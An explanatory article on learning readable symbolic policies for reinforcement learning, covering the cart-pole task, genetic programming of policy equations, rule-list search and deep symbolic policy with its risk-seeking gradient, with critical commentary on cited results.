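# Symbolic policies for reinforcement learning: how readable controllers are learned and how domain knowledge can constrain them

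## What a policy is, and why a neural one is hard to read

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to control something by acting on it and receiving a number, the reward, after each action. The agent learns a policy, a rule that turns the current situation into an action. In most modern systems the policy is a neural network, a long calculation whose constants are learned in training. A symbolic policy does the same job with a short equation, a few if-then rules, a decision tree or a small program. Much of the demand for such policies comes from industry. In *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming*, Hein, Udluft and Runkler (2017) expected the engineers who look after wind and gas turbines to accept a learned controller more readily if they could understand it.

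### Balancing a pole on a cart

The cart-pole task is a standard exercise in reinforcement learning. A cart runs along a straight track with a pole hinged to its top, and the agent has to keep the pole from falling by pushing the cart left or right. The state describes the situation at one instant and consists of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Past states add no further information. Positive values mean "to the right", and an angle of zero means the pole is upright.

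In the version Hein and colleagues used, the agent chooses a force between −10 and +10 newtons every 0.025 seconds. If the pole leans more than 0.7 radians (about 40 degrees) or the cart strays more than 2.4 metres from the middle, the attempt has failed and cannot recover. The reward is 0 while the pole is within 0.25 radians of upright and the cart is within half a metre of the middle, −1 after a failure, and −0.1 otherwise. Many other studies use a simpler version from OpenAI's Gym toolkit, which has only two actions (a fixed push left or a fixed push right) and gives one point per time step, up to 500.

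A good action now may pay off only later, so the agent does not chase the next reward alone. It tries to maximise the return, a sum in which later rewards count for less. Hein and colleagues added up 100 steps:

R = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + … + γ⁹⁹·r₁₀₀

They set the discount factor γ to 0.97, so the hundredth reward has about a twentieth of the weight of the first. A policy's score is its average return over many starting states.

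### What the network contains

For comparison with their equations, Hein and colleagues also trained a neural policy for this task. It is tiny by current standards: two hidden layers of ten units each. Every unit in the first layer multiplies the four state variables by four weights, adds an offset, and passes the sum through the function tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The second layer does the same with the ten results of the first, and the output is a weighted sum of the second layer. In symbols, with s for the state and a for the action:

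h = tanh(W₁s + b₁),  g = tanh(W₂h + b₂),  a = w₃·g + b₃

That makes 171 weights and offsets. An engineer can print all of them and calculate the force for any given state by hand, but cannot read off a general statement about the controller, such as "it pushes harder the further the pole leans". The rate at which the force changes with the angle is a product of all three sets of weights and, between them, the slope of tanh in every unit. Those slopes depend on all four state variables, so the angle's influence on the force differs from state to state, and nothing in the form of the network stops it from changing sign. The individual weights have no fixed meaning either, since swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, reorders the printout without changing the policy.

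Running the controller many times is only a limited check, because the next state may be unlike any of the tested ones. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) took agents trained on 17 Atari video games and changed the games, mostly to make them easier. In one variation of Freeway, a game about getting a chicken across a busy road, the cars stand still. Every type of agent scored markedly worse overall on the variations. Agents that work with named objects and relations had the smallest drop, about 20%.

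### An equation in the same place

Now put this in place of the network:

force = 10 × angle + angular velocity

The policy pushes the cart towards the side the pole leans to, with ten newtons for every radian of lean, plus one newton for every radian per second at which the pole is moving to that side. If the pole leans right by 0.1 radians and is falling further right at 0.5 radians per second, the cart gets a push of 1.5 newtons to the right. If the pole leans just as far but is swinging back at 1 radian per second, the two terms cancel and the cart gets no push. The influence of the angle on the force is 10 newtons per radian in every state.

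It is just as easy to see that the equation omits the cart's position and velocity. Nothing brings the cart back to the middle, so an engineer would expect it to drift. Whether a factor of 10 is enough to hold the pole up depends on the masses involved, and for an equation this simple a textbook calculation can settle it. The method in *BASIL* (2025) learned a one-rule policy for the Gym version that uses the same two variables, the pole's angle and angular velocity. It makes its correction when the angle has passed a small threshold and the angular velocity is positive, and it earned the full 500 points. A Gym episode lasts only about ten seconds, which may be too short for drift to matter.

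Programs that search for equations usually store them as expression trees, with operators inside and variables or constants at the ends:

```
          +
        /   \
       ×     angular velocity
      / \
    10   angle
```

A computer evaluates the tree from the bottom up. Counting its parts gives a simple measure of complexity. Hein and colleagues gave one point to each variable, constant, addition, subtraction and multiplication, two to a division, four to a tanh or a logical "and", and five to an "if". The experts who would receive the policy could set other weights. The equation above scores 5. Hein and colleagues then asked what their neural policies would score if written out as trees. Besides cart-pole, their tests included the mountain car, a weak car that must rock itself up a hill, and the industrial benchmark, a simulated plant with three controls and a memory of 30 past readings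 of six quantities.

| Task | Numbers fed to the network | Hidden layers | Network's complexity | Complexity of the equations shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 2 | two, of 10 units | 1,581 | 1 to 15 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | two, of 10 units | 2,471 | 1 to 15 |
| Industrial benchmark | 180 | one of 20 units, in each of three networks | 43,617 | 21 to 29 |

These counts somewhat overstate the equations' advantage. A tree cannot share its parts, so the whole first layer is repeated inside every unit of the second, and a network of 171 numbers gets a score of 2,471. But 171 numbers against one is still a large gap, and these networks are about as small as neural policies get. A count of parts cannot show whether people really understand the shorter form, which would take experiments with people.

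### What people want from a readable policy

"Interpretable" covers several wishes, and a policy can grant one of them and not the next.

A person may want to predict a policy's action by hand. Glanois, Weng and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, call a model simulatable if a person can work through it, and decomposable if each input, parameter and step makes intuitive sense by itself. Simulatability depends on size more than on form: a person can follow a network with a few hidden units but not a very deep decision tree. Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, report this problem in symbolic policies for video games, where rules that choose every joystick movement become too complex to read. Decomposability is useful even when nobody wants to calculate the action by hand. A factory-scheduling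 policy in *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) adds up five weighted features and, if the total is above zero, gives priority to the job with the most work remaining. The feature for variation among operation times has a weight of −1.84, so a planner can tell from the minus sign alone that uneven operation times count against that choice.

People also want to read a policy so that they can find mistakes before it runs. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) includes a cart-pole program that a language model wrote at its first attempt. The program uses only the pole's angle. If the angle is below 0.1 radians, it returns action 0, with a comment saying that no action is needed. In the Gym version of the task, 0 means "push left", so the program pushes the cart out from under a nearly upright pole. Anyone who knows the task can quickly spot both faults, the reliance on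 angle alone and the wrong meaning for action 0. The program scored 9.9 out of 500, while a later version that used a standard type of feedback controller scored 500.

A neural policy is also harder to edit. To stop the cart from drifting under the two-term equation, an engineer can add a term for the cart's position and leave the rest alone. In the network, no single weight corresponds to "return to the middle", and the usual remedy is more training, which may change everything else as well. In *Neural DNF-MT*, Baugh, Dickens and Russo explicitly aim to learn policies that people can edit as well as read.

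Some users need proof of how a controller will behave. For the two-term equation, bounding the force takes one line of arithmetic: if the angle is within 0.7 radians and the angular velocity is within 3 radians per second, the force cannot exceed 10 newtons. A neural network can pass every test and still be hard to prove safe. *Safe Neurosymbolic Learning with Differentiable Symbolic Execution* (2022) reports on small neural cart-pole controllers that kept the pole upright in all 100 sampled runs. Its verification procedure divided the set of starting states into 160,000 boxes and followed each for ten steps. It proved between 62% and 78% of the set safe, depending on the training method. The rest may also be safe, since such procedures err on the side of caution.

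A short formula does not prove that the pole will stay up, though, because that also depends on how the cart and pole move. *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* (2023) examined the harder task of swinging the pole up from below before balancing it. For both neural and symbolic controllers, it found starting points from which the system settles into bad behaviour and stays there. In the pair of examples plotted, the symbolic controller did far worse, with an accumulated penalty of 37,746 over 2,000 steps against −306 for the neural one.

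Finally, people want controllers that can run on cheap hardware. The equation needs one multiplication and one addition per decision, while the small network needs 150 multiplications and 20 evaluations of tanh. Even a modest chip can do either 40 times a second, but the saving starts to matter with the much larger networks that harder tasks require.

### Readable by construction, or explained afterwards

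Some kinds of explanation don't require giving up the neural policy. Glanois and colleagues use *interpretability* only for a property of the model itself, and *explainability* for efforts to make sense of an opaque model afterwards, from outside. These explanations can be global, about the agent's general behaviour, or local, about one decision. *TREX* (2026) gives the example of counterfactual methods, which model alternative scenarios to show why the agent took one action rather than another.

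An explanation of a neural policy can look right even when the policy is wrong. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in Pong, the video game in which two paddles bat a ball back and forth. The neural agents scored well, and importance maps, which highlight the parts of the image that most affect the decision, sensibly picked out the ball and both paddles. Yet when the researchers hid the opponent's paddle, the agent could no longer even catch the ball. The opponent's program makes its paddle follow the ball, and the agent had learned to steer by that paddle. An importance map shows which parts of the image matter, but not how the network uses them.

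Delfosse and colleagues also built agents that compute named relations, such as the distance between two objects, and feed them to a decision tree that chooses an action. These agents can learn the same shortcut, but the opponent's paddle then appears by name in the tree. The researchers could therefore force the agent to attend to the ball by removing the paddle from the distance relation.

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes surrogate models, which are readable policies that learn to imitate an opaque one. A surrogate can either replace the original policy or serve only to explain it. If it replaces the original, people can read the policy that is actually running, and any difference between the two affects only how well the system is controlled. If the original network stays in control, the surrogate describes it incorrectly wherever the two differ.

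### What an expert knows before learning starts

An engineer who reads the two-term equation judges it against what they already know. For the cart-pole, this domain knowledge includes the following:

- Units. Radians and radians per second do not add up. The equation makes sense only if the 10 stands for newtons per radian and an unwritten 1 converts the angular velocity in the same way.
- Signs and monotonic relations, meaning that one quantity always rises (or always falls) with another. If the pole tilts left, the cart must accelerate left, as *Stochastic Policy Gradient Ascent in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2018) notes in checking a learned policy. Some signs take more thought. A cart that is too far right must first move further right, so that the pole tips left and the cart can follow it back.
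- Limits on the action, here 10 newtons either way.
- The relevant variables. Colour is useless in Pong, but in Ms. Pac-Man it separates the dangerous ghosts from the vulnerable ones.
- Known forms of controller. Engineers typically balance a cart-pole with a linear quadratic regulator, which multiplies each of the four state variables by a constant and adds up the results. The constants come from minimising a cost on deviations and on effort. *Learning Programmatically Structured Representations with Perceptor Gradients* (2019) takes this controller as given and trains a network only to extract the four variables from camera images.
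- Forbidden states, such as a cart more than 2.4 metres from the middle.

Crochepierre, Boudjeloud-Assala and Barbesant (2022), in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Domain-Knowledge Inclusion Using Grammar Guided Symbolic Regression*, object that most methods for learning symbolic policies don't build domain knowledge into the learning, so a readable policy can still contradict what experts know. Their criticism covers both the genetic programming of Hein and colleagues and *Discovering symbolic policies with deep reinforcement learning* (2021), in which a neural network writes the equations.

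## Evolving policy equations with genetic programming

The search method partly determines whether a learned equation agrees with what experts know. Genetic programming, the oldest method in use, keeps a population of programs, gives each a score called its fitness, and breeds the next population from the better ones. John Koza's 1992 book made the technique widely known, and researchers soon applied it to control. In 1999 Shimooka and Fujimoto evolved equations for the force on a cart carrying an inverted pendulum. In 2002 Keane, Koza and Streeter evolved a general-purpose controller that outperformed conventional ones on a set of typical industrial plants.

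In 2012 Maes, Fonteneau and colleagues tried another way to get short formulas. They first listed a large set of simple candidates, then treated the choice among them as a bandit problem, dividing a limited number of trials among them to find the best one. Hein and colleagues object that the number of candidates explodes when a task needs longer formulas. They also point out that much of the earlier evolutionary work needed either a fitness function designed by an expert for the task or an exact simulator, and that industry often has neither.

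### From a log file to a simulator

Gas turbine operators will not let a half-evolved equation run the machine to test it, so the method of Hein and colleagues starts from the records that most plants already keep. Each entry contains a state, the action taken in it, the next state and the reward. Any controller, even a random one, can produce the records as long as it tries enough different actions. For the cart-pole, Hein and colleagues recorded 10,000 random pushes of 0.025 seconds each, or a little over four minutes of motion.

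They then train a world model, a learned simulator of the system. For the cart-pole, it consists of four small neural networks, one per state variable. Each network receives the whole state and the force, and predicts how much its variable will change in the next step, which often worked better than predicting the new value. Adding the four changes to the old state gives the new state, which determines the reward. The equations are the policies, and they have to control this simulated cart-pole.

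To score an equation π, the program puts the model g into a starting state s₀, computes the action from the equation and the next state from the model, and repeats this for T steps:

s₁ = g(s₀, π(s₀)),  s₂ = g(s₁, π(s₁)),  and so on

The rewards from these T steps add up to the discounted return R(s₀, π).

The fitness is the average of these returns over a fixed set S of starting states, with a weight w for how likely each start is:

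F(π) = (1/|S|) · Σ w(s)·R(s, π),  summed over all s in S

The search needs no other information about the task. It has no examples of good balancing and no equations of motion.

### Breeding the equations

The first population for the cart-pole consists of 1,000 random expression trees, each at most five levels deep. The trees combine the state variables, constants between −20 and 20, the values true and false, the four arithmetic operations, "and", "or", "if", the comparisons < and >, tanh and the absolute value. Hein and colleagues score complexity as before, with 1 point for "+" and 5 for "if", using weights from Eureqa, a commercial program for fitting equations to data.

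Parents come from tournaments. The program draws three equations at random and picks the fittest, so a mediocre equation sometimes gets through when it meets two worse ones. Two winners then exchange branches, which is called crossover. Suppose that the two-term equation from the previous section meets one that reacts only to velocities, and that the cuts fall at the brackets:

```
  Parent A (5 points)             Parent B (5 points)

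        +                               ×
      /   \                           /   \
     ×   [angular velocity]          4    [+]
    / \                                  /   \
  10  angle               angular velocity   cart velocity
```

The program swaps the bracketed branches, and two children result:

child 1 = 10 × angle + (angular velocity + cart velocity)  (7 points)

child 2 = 4 × angular velocity  (3 points)

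The second child ignores the angle and will probably let the pole fall. The first child reacts to the cart's motion, which parent A did not, and the reaction has the right sign because the equation pushes further right when the cart rolls right. This improvement arose by chance, and most crossovers produce no such gain. The only rule is that the cuts must be compatible, so that a true-or-false branch does not end up where a number belongs.

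Crossover moves constants between equations but cannot adjust them, so the program copies the best equations at each complexity and redraws their constants. Each new constant comes from a normal distribution centered on the old value, with a standard deviation of 10% of that value, so a factor of 10 might become 11.3 or 9.2. The best copy enters the new population only if it beats the original. A separate step simplifies equations by replacing a branch such as 3 + 4 with 7, which also frees room under the depth limit.

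Crossover supplies 45% of the next generation, unchanged tournament winners 5%, simplified equations 10%, and equations with adjusted constants another 10%. The remaining 30% are new random trees. This is a large share, but Hein and colleagues found that smaller populations with fewer new trees often converged too early on a mediocre solution.

After 1,000 generations, the program returns the best equation it has found at each level of complexity. Engineers can then decide whether the extra return justifies two more terms. They also choose the variables, the operators and the complexity weights, and these choices are about all the domain knowledge the search uses. Nothing in the procedure prevents Child 1 from adding radians per second to metres per second. Typed and grammar-guided versions of genetic programming can rule out such sums.

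### How well the equations control

Hein and colleagues ran the search ten times on each of three tasks and trained a neural policy on the same world model for comparison. They report results as penalties, which are negated returns, so lower is better.

| Task | Equations per generation | Starting states | Steps per trial | Network's penalty in the model | Equations' penalty in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
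| Mountain car | 100 | 1,000 | 200 | 41.0 | median 41.8 from complexity 5 |
| Cart-pole | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 27.1 | median 27.5 or less from complexity 13 |
| Industrial benchmark | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 165.5 | median higher, one run slightly lower |

Even an equation with a single variable could drive the mountain car to the top of the hill, and longer equations only got it there sooner. The single-variable equation was "force = velocity", which pushes the car in whichever direction it is already moving.

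The cart-pole penalties are best read as relative scores. With the published reward and discount, the penalty is at most about 3.2 points for a trial without a failure and about 32 for an immediate failure. An average of 27 makes sense only if failure was unavoidable from most of the starting states or if the experiment used a different scale. The ten runs agreed closely. Their equations used the same variables and nearly the same ratios between the constants, and differed mainly in a factor that multiplied the whole expression. On the industrial benchmark, too, the equations for one of the three controls (the "shift") always combined the external load with the shift reading from two to four steps earlier. This agreement suggests that the equations reflect something about the task rather than the luck of one run, although all ten runs used the same world model and would have shared its errors.

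Since the benchmarks are themselves simulations, Hein and colleagues could then run every policy on the true dynamics, where the ranking changed. On both the cart-pole and the industrial benchmark, the median equation beat the network from about complexity 11 upward. They conclude that the network had exploited inaccuracies in the world model. Training changes the weights in whatever way raises the score, and some actions score well only because the model mispredicts their effects. An equation with two or three constants can fit far fewer of these errors than a network with 171 adjustable numbers.

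This is plausible, but there are other explanations. The final test used new starting states as well as new dynamics, so the network may have overfitted to the old starting states rather than to the model's errors. Testing each policy on all four combinations of old and new starting states and dynamics would separate the two effects. Hein and colleagues also report only one network per task, against ten runs for the equations, and a single network can turn out badly by chance. The most direct test would be to train networks on the true simulator, where their disadvantage should disappear if model errors caused it. On a real plant, where no true simulator exists, engineers could train a second world model on a different part of the log and distrust any policy that scores much worse on that model.

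Hein and colleagues also evolved equations to copy the network's actions instead of maximising the return. These equations worked about as well on the mountain car but failed on the industrial benchmark.

Hein, Limmer and Runkler (2020) later built a physical cart-pole and recorded people trying to balance it by hand, as described in *Interpretable Control by Reinforcement Learning*. From those recordings alone, their program learned an equation that balanced the real pole at the first attempt. This is a single success on one machine, but it was achieved under the conditions the method was designed for: existing data, no exact simulator and no experiments on the equipment during learning.

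### Equations with a memory

Part of the industrial benchmark's state is hidden, so its policy equations take past readings as well as current ones. A policy can also have its own memory, made up of one or more extra variables. Each variable has an equation for how it changes, and the search evolves these equations together with the one for the action.

Suppose the cart-pole had no sensor for angular velocity. A policy could make up for it with one memory variable m:

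change in m per second = 20 × (angle − m)

force = 10 × angle + 20 × (angle − m)

The memory m follows the angle with a short delay. If the pole turns at a steady 0.5 radians per second, m settles 0.025 radians behind the angle, and multiplying this lag by 20 gives 0.5. The second term therefore recovers the angular velocity, and the pair of equations does nearly the same job as the two-term policy without needing the sensor.

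Such a policy is harder to check by hand because the same reading can lead to different forces, depending on what happened before. It is also harder to find because neither equation is much use without the other, so finding only one earns little reward. Gradient descent, the usual way to train networks with memory, can tune the constant 20 but cannot turn one formula into another, which makes evolution a natural candidate.

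### Graphs, and robots with several motors

A tree has to repeat a calculation wherever it needs the result. Linear genetic programming avoids this by evolving a list of instructions that write to numbered registers:

```
r1 = 10 × angle
r2 = tanh(cart position)
r0 = r1 + angular velocity
```

Here r0 is the force. Later lines can reuse r1 any number of times, so the program forms a graph rather than a tree. The line for r2 has no effect because r2 is never used. Cartesian genetic programming also allows reuse, with numbered nodes that each list their inputs by number. Nadizar, Medvet and Wilson (2024), in *Naturally Interpretable Control Policies via Graph-Based Genetic Programming*, tested both methods on eight simulated robots. They found the results competitive with leading reinforcement-learning algorithms, and the graphs tended to stay small enough for them to explain what the policies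 did.

The number of motors makes a big difference, however. *Multi-Action Tangled Program Graphs for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Control* (Vacher, Beuve and colleagues, 2026) reports, in a summary of the eight-robot comparison, that the evolved programs matched or outperformed neural policies on robots with up to three actions but did worse on robots with more. Each motor needs its own expression, and the expressions have to work together.

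Vacher and colleagues therefore use a method called MAPLE, which evolves agents made up of one program per motor. They tested it on the Half Cheetah, a flat two-legged runner with six motors, using five kinds of obstacle, including a jump, a wall, a low tunnel and stairs with holes. Populations of 1,000 MAPLE agents learned to get past each obstacle separately, although one of the five runs on the stairs failed completely. Soft actor-critic, a strong neural method, learned the tunnel quickly but cleared the jump in only one of five runs and never cleared the wall.

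The evolved specialists scored near zero on every obstacle they had not trained on. To get one policy for all five obstacles, Vacher and colleagues evolved a second layer of programs that selects which MAPLE agent acts, and they changed how parents are chosen. Their lexicase selection goes through the obstacles in random order and at each one keeps only the agents that do best on it. An agent that does very well on the stairs but badly elsewhere can then survive, whereas selection by average score would eliminate it. The two changes together did significantly better on the full course than either alone. People can follow the upper layer's decisions, partly because the policy receives the obstacle's type and position directly as inputs.

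Even a short formula can be opaque. Wilson (2023), in *Evolutionary Methods for Interpretable Control*, shows policies that Videau and colleagues evolved in 2022 for several simulated robots. One of the three equations for the Hopper, a one-legged jumper, reads as follows (with rounded constants):

action 3 = sin(sin(s₇) − sin(s₈) − s₁₀ × (s₁ − log(|s₈ × s₃| + 0.0001) − 5.86))

The equation fits on one line, and the robot's return was similar to that of neural policies. But it takes patience to work out whether the action goes up or down when s₈ increases, and the answer changes from state to state, as it does in a neural network.

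According to *Searching for a Diversity of Interpretable Graph Control Policies* (Nadizar and Wilson, 2024), graph-based search can get stuck in local optima, where no small change improves a policy although much better policies exist, and the solutions it finds can be fragile. Crossover is also crude because it cuts programs without regard to which parts depend on each other. In *Optimal Mixing in Graph-Based GP for Control*, Nadizar, Pietropolli and Medvet (2026) tested an algorithm that tries to learn those dependencies and move the dependent parts together, but according to the paper's subtitle, the dependencies "Are Hardly Captured".

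### Rule lists and code that does nothing

To deal with local optima, Nadizar and Wilson keep a collection of good policies that differ from each other, an approach called quality-diversity. *BASIL* applies it to policies written as ordered lists of rules such as "if the velocity is above 0, push right". The first rule whose conditions all hold decides the action, and a fallback covers the remaining cases. Fitness is the average return over five episodes minus a penalty for each condition. Policies are placed in a grid by their number of rules and the average size of their thresholds. Each cell keeps only its best policy, and parents are chosen from the best across the grid. A short list can therefore stay in the grid even if a longer one performs slightly better.

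With 200 policies per generation, the search solved the cart-pole in five generations and less than four seconds. The rule it found pushes right if the angle is above −0.02 and the angular velocity is above −0.30, and otherwise pushes left. Because the velocity threshold is −0.30, the rule also pushes right when the pole is slowly swinging back, although *BASIL* paraphrases this condition as a positive velocity. A deep Q-network (DQN), a standard neural method, took 63 seconds to reach the same score.

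The other two tasks were the mountain car and the acrobot, a double pendulum that must swing its tip up to a certain height. *BASIL* beat the network on both, but most of the conditions in its published rule lists have no effect. The last column of the table below follows from the rules and the ranges of the variables in Gym.

| Task | *BASIL*'s score | DQN's score | Conditions in the list | Conditions that can change the action |
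|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 500 | 2 | 2 |
| Mountain car | −88.7 | −108.2 | 7 | 1 |
| Acrobot | −75.1 | −94.2 | 7 | 2 |

The mountain-car list has five rules. The first pushes right whenever the velocity is positive. The second pushes left, and the third requires a speed that the car cannot reach at the positions where the rule applies. The fourth pushes left if the position is below 0.60, which is always true because Gym ends the episode at 0.5, so the fifth rule is never reached. The list therefore reduces to pushing in the direction of motion, the same policy that Hein and colleagues found with a single variable. In the acrobot list, the first rule requires the sine of an angle to be below −4, which is impossible, and the third gives the same action as the fallback. *BASIL* nevertheless describes the three rules as three distinct behaviours, and a reader who trusts every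 rule in such a list will likewise find meaning in rules that never run.

Genetic programming is prone to this kind of growth, called bloat. Useless code does not lower a program's return, so selection does not remove it. It can even be an advantage, because if crossover cuts into code that does nothing, the child works as well as its parent, while a cut into a compact program usually breaks something. Programs with useless code therefore leave more working offspring, and the useless code spreads.

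There are several defences against needless terms and conditions, none of them complete. Hein and colleagues cap the depth and total complexity and simplify some of the trees. Their tournaments ignore length, but the final list holds only the best equation at each complexity, so a padded equation gets onto it only if no other equation of that complexity performs better. *BASIL* penalises every condition, but its run on the mountain car stopped after seven generations, as soon as the score was good enough, which left little time for unnecessary conditions to be removed. A simplifier that uses only the form of a program cannot remove a condition like "position below 0.60", because recognising it as redundant requires domain knowledge, namely the range of the variable.

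*BASIL* tried more than a thousand policies on only five episodes each, so part of the best policy's score probably comes from easy starting positions. The mountain-car list is equivalent to a policy with one condition, so it cannot really be better than that policy.

### The cost of trying so many candidates

Genetic programming learns only by running candidate equations. For the cart-pole, Hein and colleagues scored 1,000 equations in each of 1,000 generations, running each equation from 1,000 starting states for up to 100 steps. A full run of the search therefore took up to 100 billion simulated steps, or nearly 80 years of balancing, in a model built from four minutes of data. A computer can score the equations within a generation in parallel, but the generations must run one after another, which is another reason Hein and colleagues prefer large populations to long runs. Such an intensive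 search is also likely to find any error in the model that a short equation can exploit.

Gumin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search*, decided against evolution for three reasons. In some of their 14 games, a whole random population may score zero, which leaves selection no basis for preferring one program over another. Crossover and mutation would keep recreating redundant programs that the team had deliberately excluded. Bloated programs are also hard for game designers to edit. Instead, they tried every program from shortest to longest, an approach closer to that of Maes and colleagues.

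Gumin and colleagues face the difficulty Hein and colleagues had raised, that the number of possible expressions grows very quickly with their size. They illustrate it with a toy language that has one variable and one two-input operator. The number of expressions up to depth d is N(d) = 1 + N(d−1)², which gives 1, 2, 5, 26, 677 and 458,330 for depths 0 to 5, and about 210 billion for depth 6. They limit this growth with dozens of "antipatterns", forms that the search must never build. For example, the search skips "not (not A)", and every larger program containing it, because A is equivalent and shorter. They also reduce the number of trials. A policy's score is its worst result over several random levels of the game, so testing can stop at the first level where the policy does worse than the current best. On average, a policy needed only 1.07 trials.

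This let a laptop test about two million policies per game in 20 minutes. Gumin and colleagues compared the winners with neural policies trained with proximal policy optimisation, a standard algorithm, for an average of 140 minutes per game. The programs had higher worst-level scores in nine of the 14 games. In the dodgeball game, the network scored 0 on its worst level and 1.9 on average, while the best program scored 12 on its worst level. The game gives no reward until a thrown ball reaches its target, which random play seldom achieves. The network had the higher average over all games, mostly because of two of them. In one, it pressed a button far more often than the programs' language allows and scored 157, compared with 21 for the programs.

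Neither result is a clean comparison of search methods, because the networks were not trained for the worst level and the language helped the programs by referring directly to the ball and the target. The language also has a limitation that evolved equations do not. To keep the enumeration small, Gumin and colleagues allow only one numerical constant, 2.5, so their search cannot tune a threshold or a gain. For example, doubling 2.5 twice gives the factor of 10 in the cart-pole equation, but doubling and multiplying cannot produce 9 or 11.

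## Training a neural network to write policy equations

*Discovering symbolic policies with deep reinforcement learning* introduces deep symbolic policy, a method that trains a neural network to write policy equations. The network's weights can record which combinations of symbols have tended to score well over the whole search. In genetic programming, earlier scores affect new equations only through the current population. When Gumin and colleagues enumerate programs, the score of one program has no effect on which program comes next.

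The method uses reinforcement learning at two levels. At the lower level, a finished equation controls the cart-pole for some episodes, computing a force from each state. The equation stays fixed throughout. At the upper level, its average return becomes a single reward for the network that wrote it. For this network, the state is the part of the equation written so far, an action is the next symbol, and the reward comes only when the equation is complete. Only the network's weights change during training. At the end, the engineers keep the best equation and discard the network, so the controller that runs on the machine contains no network that would need to be interpreted.

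### One symbol at a time

*Deep symbolic regression* (Petersen, Mundhenk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the equation-writing network to find equations that fit a table of data. Deep symbolic policy scores each equation by the return it earns as a policy instead of by its fit to data.

The writer is a recurrent network, which carries an internal memory from each step to the next. It works through the expression tree from the top, finishing each left branch before it starts the right one. At every step it gives a probability to each token in a fixed library of operators, variables and constants, and the program draws one token at random according to these probabilities. For the two-term cart-pole equation, the steps are:

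| Step | Operator above | Neighbour on the left | Token drawn | Places still to fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | + | 2 |
| 2 | + | none | × | 3 |
| 3 | × | none | 10 | 2 |
| 4 | × | 10 | angle | 1 |
| 5 | + | × | angular velocity | 0 |

The second and third columns show the network's inputs. Petersen and colleagues chose them because the previous token may be far from the new one in the tree. At step 5, for example, the previous token is "angle", but the new token belongs directly under the plus sign, next to the multiplication. The equation is complete when there are no places left to fill, so the network's choices also determine its length. Because tokens are drawn one at a time, the program can set a token's probability to zero wherever it would break a rule, such as a ban on putting a sine inside a sine.

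The probability of an equation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. An untrained network with a library of 15 tokens gives each token a probability of 1/15, so it produces the equation above about once in 760,000 attempts. Training has to make the right equation more likely without anyone knowing in advance which one it is.

### From the ordinary gradient to the risk-seeking one

Write p(τ) for the probability that the writer produces equation τ, and R(τ) for the equation's score. The ordinary aim is to raise the average score J over everything the writer produces:

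J = Σ p(τ)·R(τ),  summed over all equations τ

The gradient ∇J is the direction in which to change the writer's weights so that J rises fastest. The scores do not depend on the weights, only the probabilities do, and ∇p equals p·∇log p. Therefore

∇J = Σ R(τ)·∇p(τ) = Σ p(τ)·R(τ)·∇log p(τ)

The last expression is again an average over equations that the writer produces, so a batch of samples is enough to estimate it without differentiating the cart-pole simulator. Subtracting a constant b from every score makes the estimate less noisy. It leaves the average gradient unchanged because the probabilities always add up to 1, so their changes cancel. Equations that score above b become more likely, and those that score below b become less likely.

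Maximizing the average score is the wrong aim when only one of a network's equations will be used. Suppose one network always writes equations that score 400, while another writes equations that score 50, except for one in twenty that scores 500. The averages are 400 and 72.5, so the ordinary gradient favours the first network. Engineers would prefer the second, because they can keep an equation that scores 500 and discard the rest.

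Petersen and colleagues therefore maximise the average score of only the best fraction ε of the equations, for example the best 5%. Let q be the score that separates this top group from the rest, and let f(r) be the density of scores, that is, how often the writer's equations score about r. The new aim is

J_top = (1/ε)·∫ r·f(r) dr,  from q up to the highest possible score

A change in the weights now has two effects. It changes how often each score occurs, and it moves the threshold q:

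∇J_top = (1/ε)·[∫ r·∇f(r) dr − q·f(q)·∇q]

The second term looks awkward, since nobody knows how q will move. But the share of equations above q is ε by definition and cannot change, so

0 = ∫ ∇f(r) dr − f(q)·∇q

This allows us to replace f(q)·∇q with ∫ ∇f(r) dr. The unknown movement drops out, and the same logarithm step as before gives the risk-seeking policy gradient:

∇J_top = average of (R(τ) − q)·∇log p(τ) over equations with R(τ) ≥ q

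The risk-seeking gradient excludes equations that score below the threshold and subtracts the threshold from the remaining scores, whereas the ordinary gradient includes every equation and allows any constant to be subtracted. For example, if ε is 5% and the top five equations in a batch of 100 score 500, 480, 450, 430 and 400, the threshold is 400. Those five equations then have weights of 100, 80, 50, 30 and 0, and the other 95 don't affect the update. The term "risk-seeking" comes from finance and robust control, where the same derivation, applied to the worst few percent of outcomes, produces cautious policies.

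Hayes, Da Silva and colleagues (2025) prove in *Deep Symbolic Optimization* that the two aims can have the same optimum. If the network is flexible enough to put all its probability on any single equation, and one equation is better than all others, then the average score is also highest when the network produces only that equation. The aims still differ during training, because a network that has settled on reliable, mediocre equations lowers its average score when it starts to try others.

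Petersen and colleagues showed this on 12 standard test expressions. They ran each method 100 times on each expression and counted how often it recovered the exact expression within two million attempts. The risk-seeking gradient succeeded in 83.6% of runs and the ordinary one in 46.7%, although both used the same network and had their settings tuned. A standard genetic programming package succeeded in 60.1%. For a sum of the first six powers of x, the risk-seeking gradient succeeded in 100% of runs and the ordinary one in 1%. For the square root of x, the ordinary gradient finished with a higher average score over the batch, but the risk-seeking gradient's best equation was better.

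These tests use fixed data, so an equation gets the same score every time. In control, the score depends on the starting states, and Petersen and colleagues themselves write that the average is the right aim for control problems. Deep symbolic policy scores each equation by its mean return over episodes, because a good policy should do well on average. It then trains the network on the top-scoring group of equations rather than the average over all of them, because only the best equation matters.

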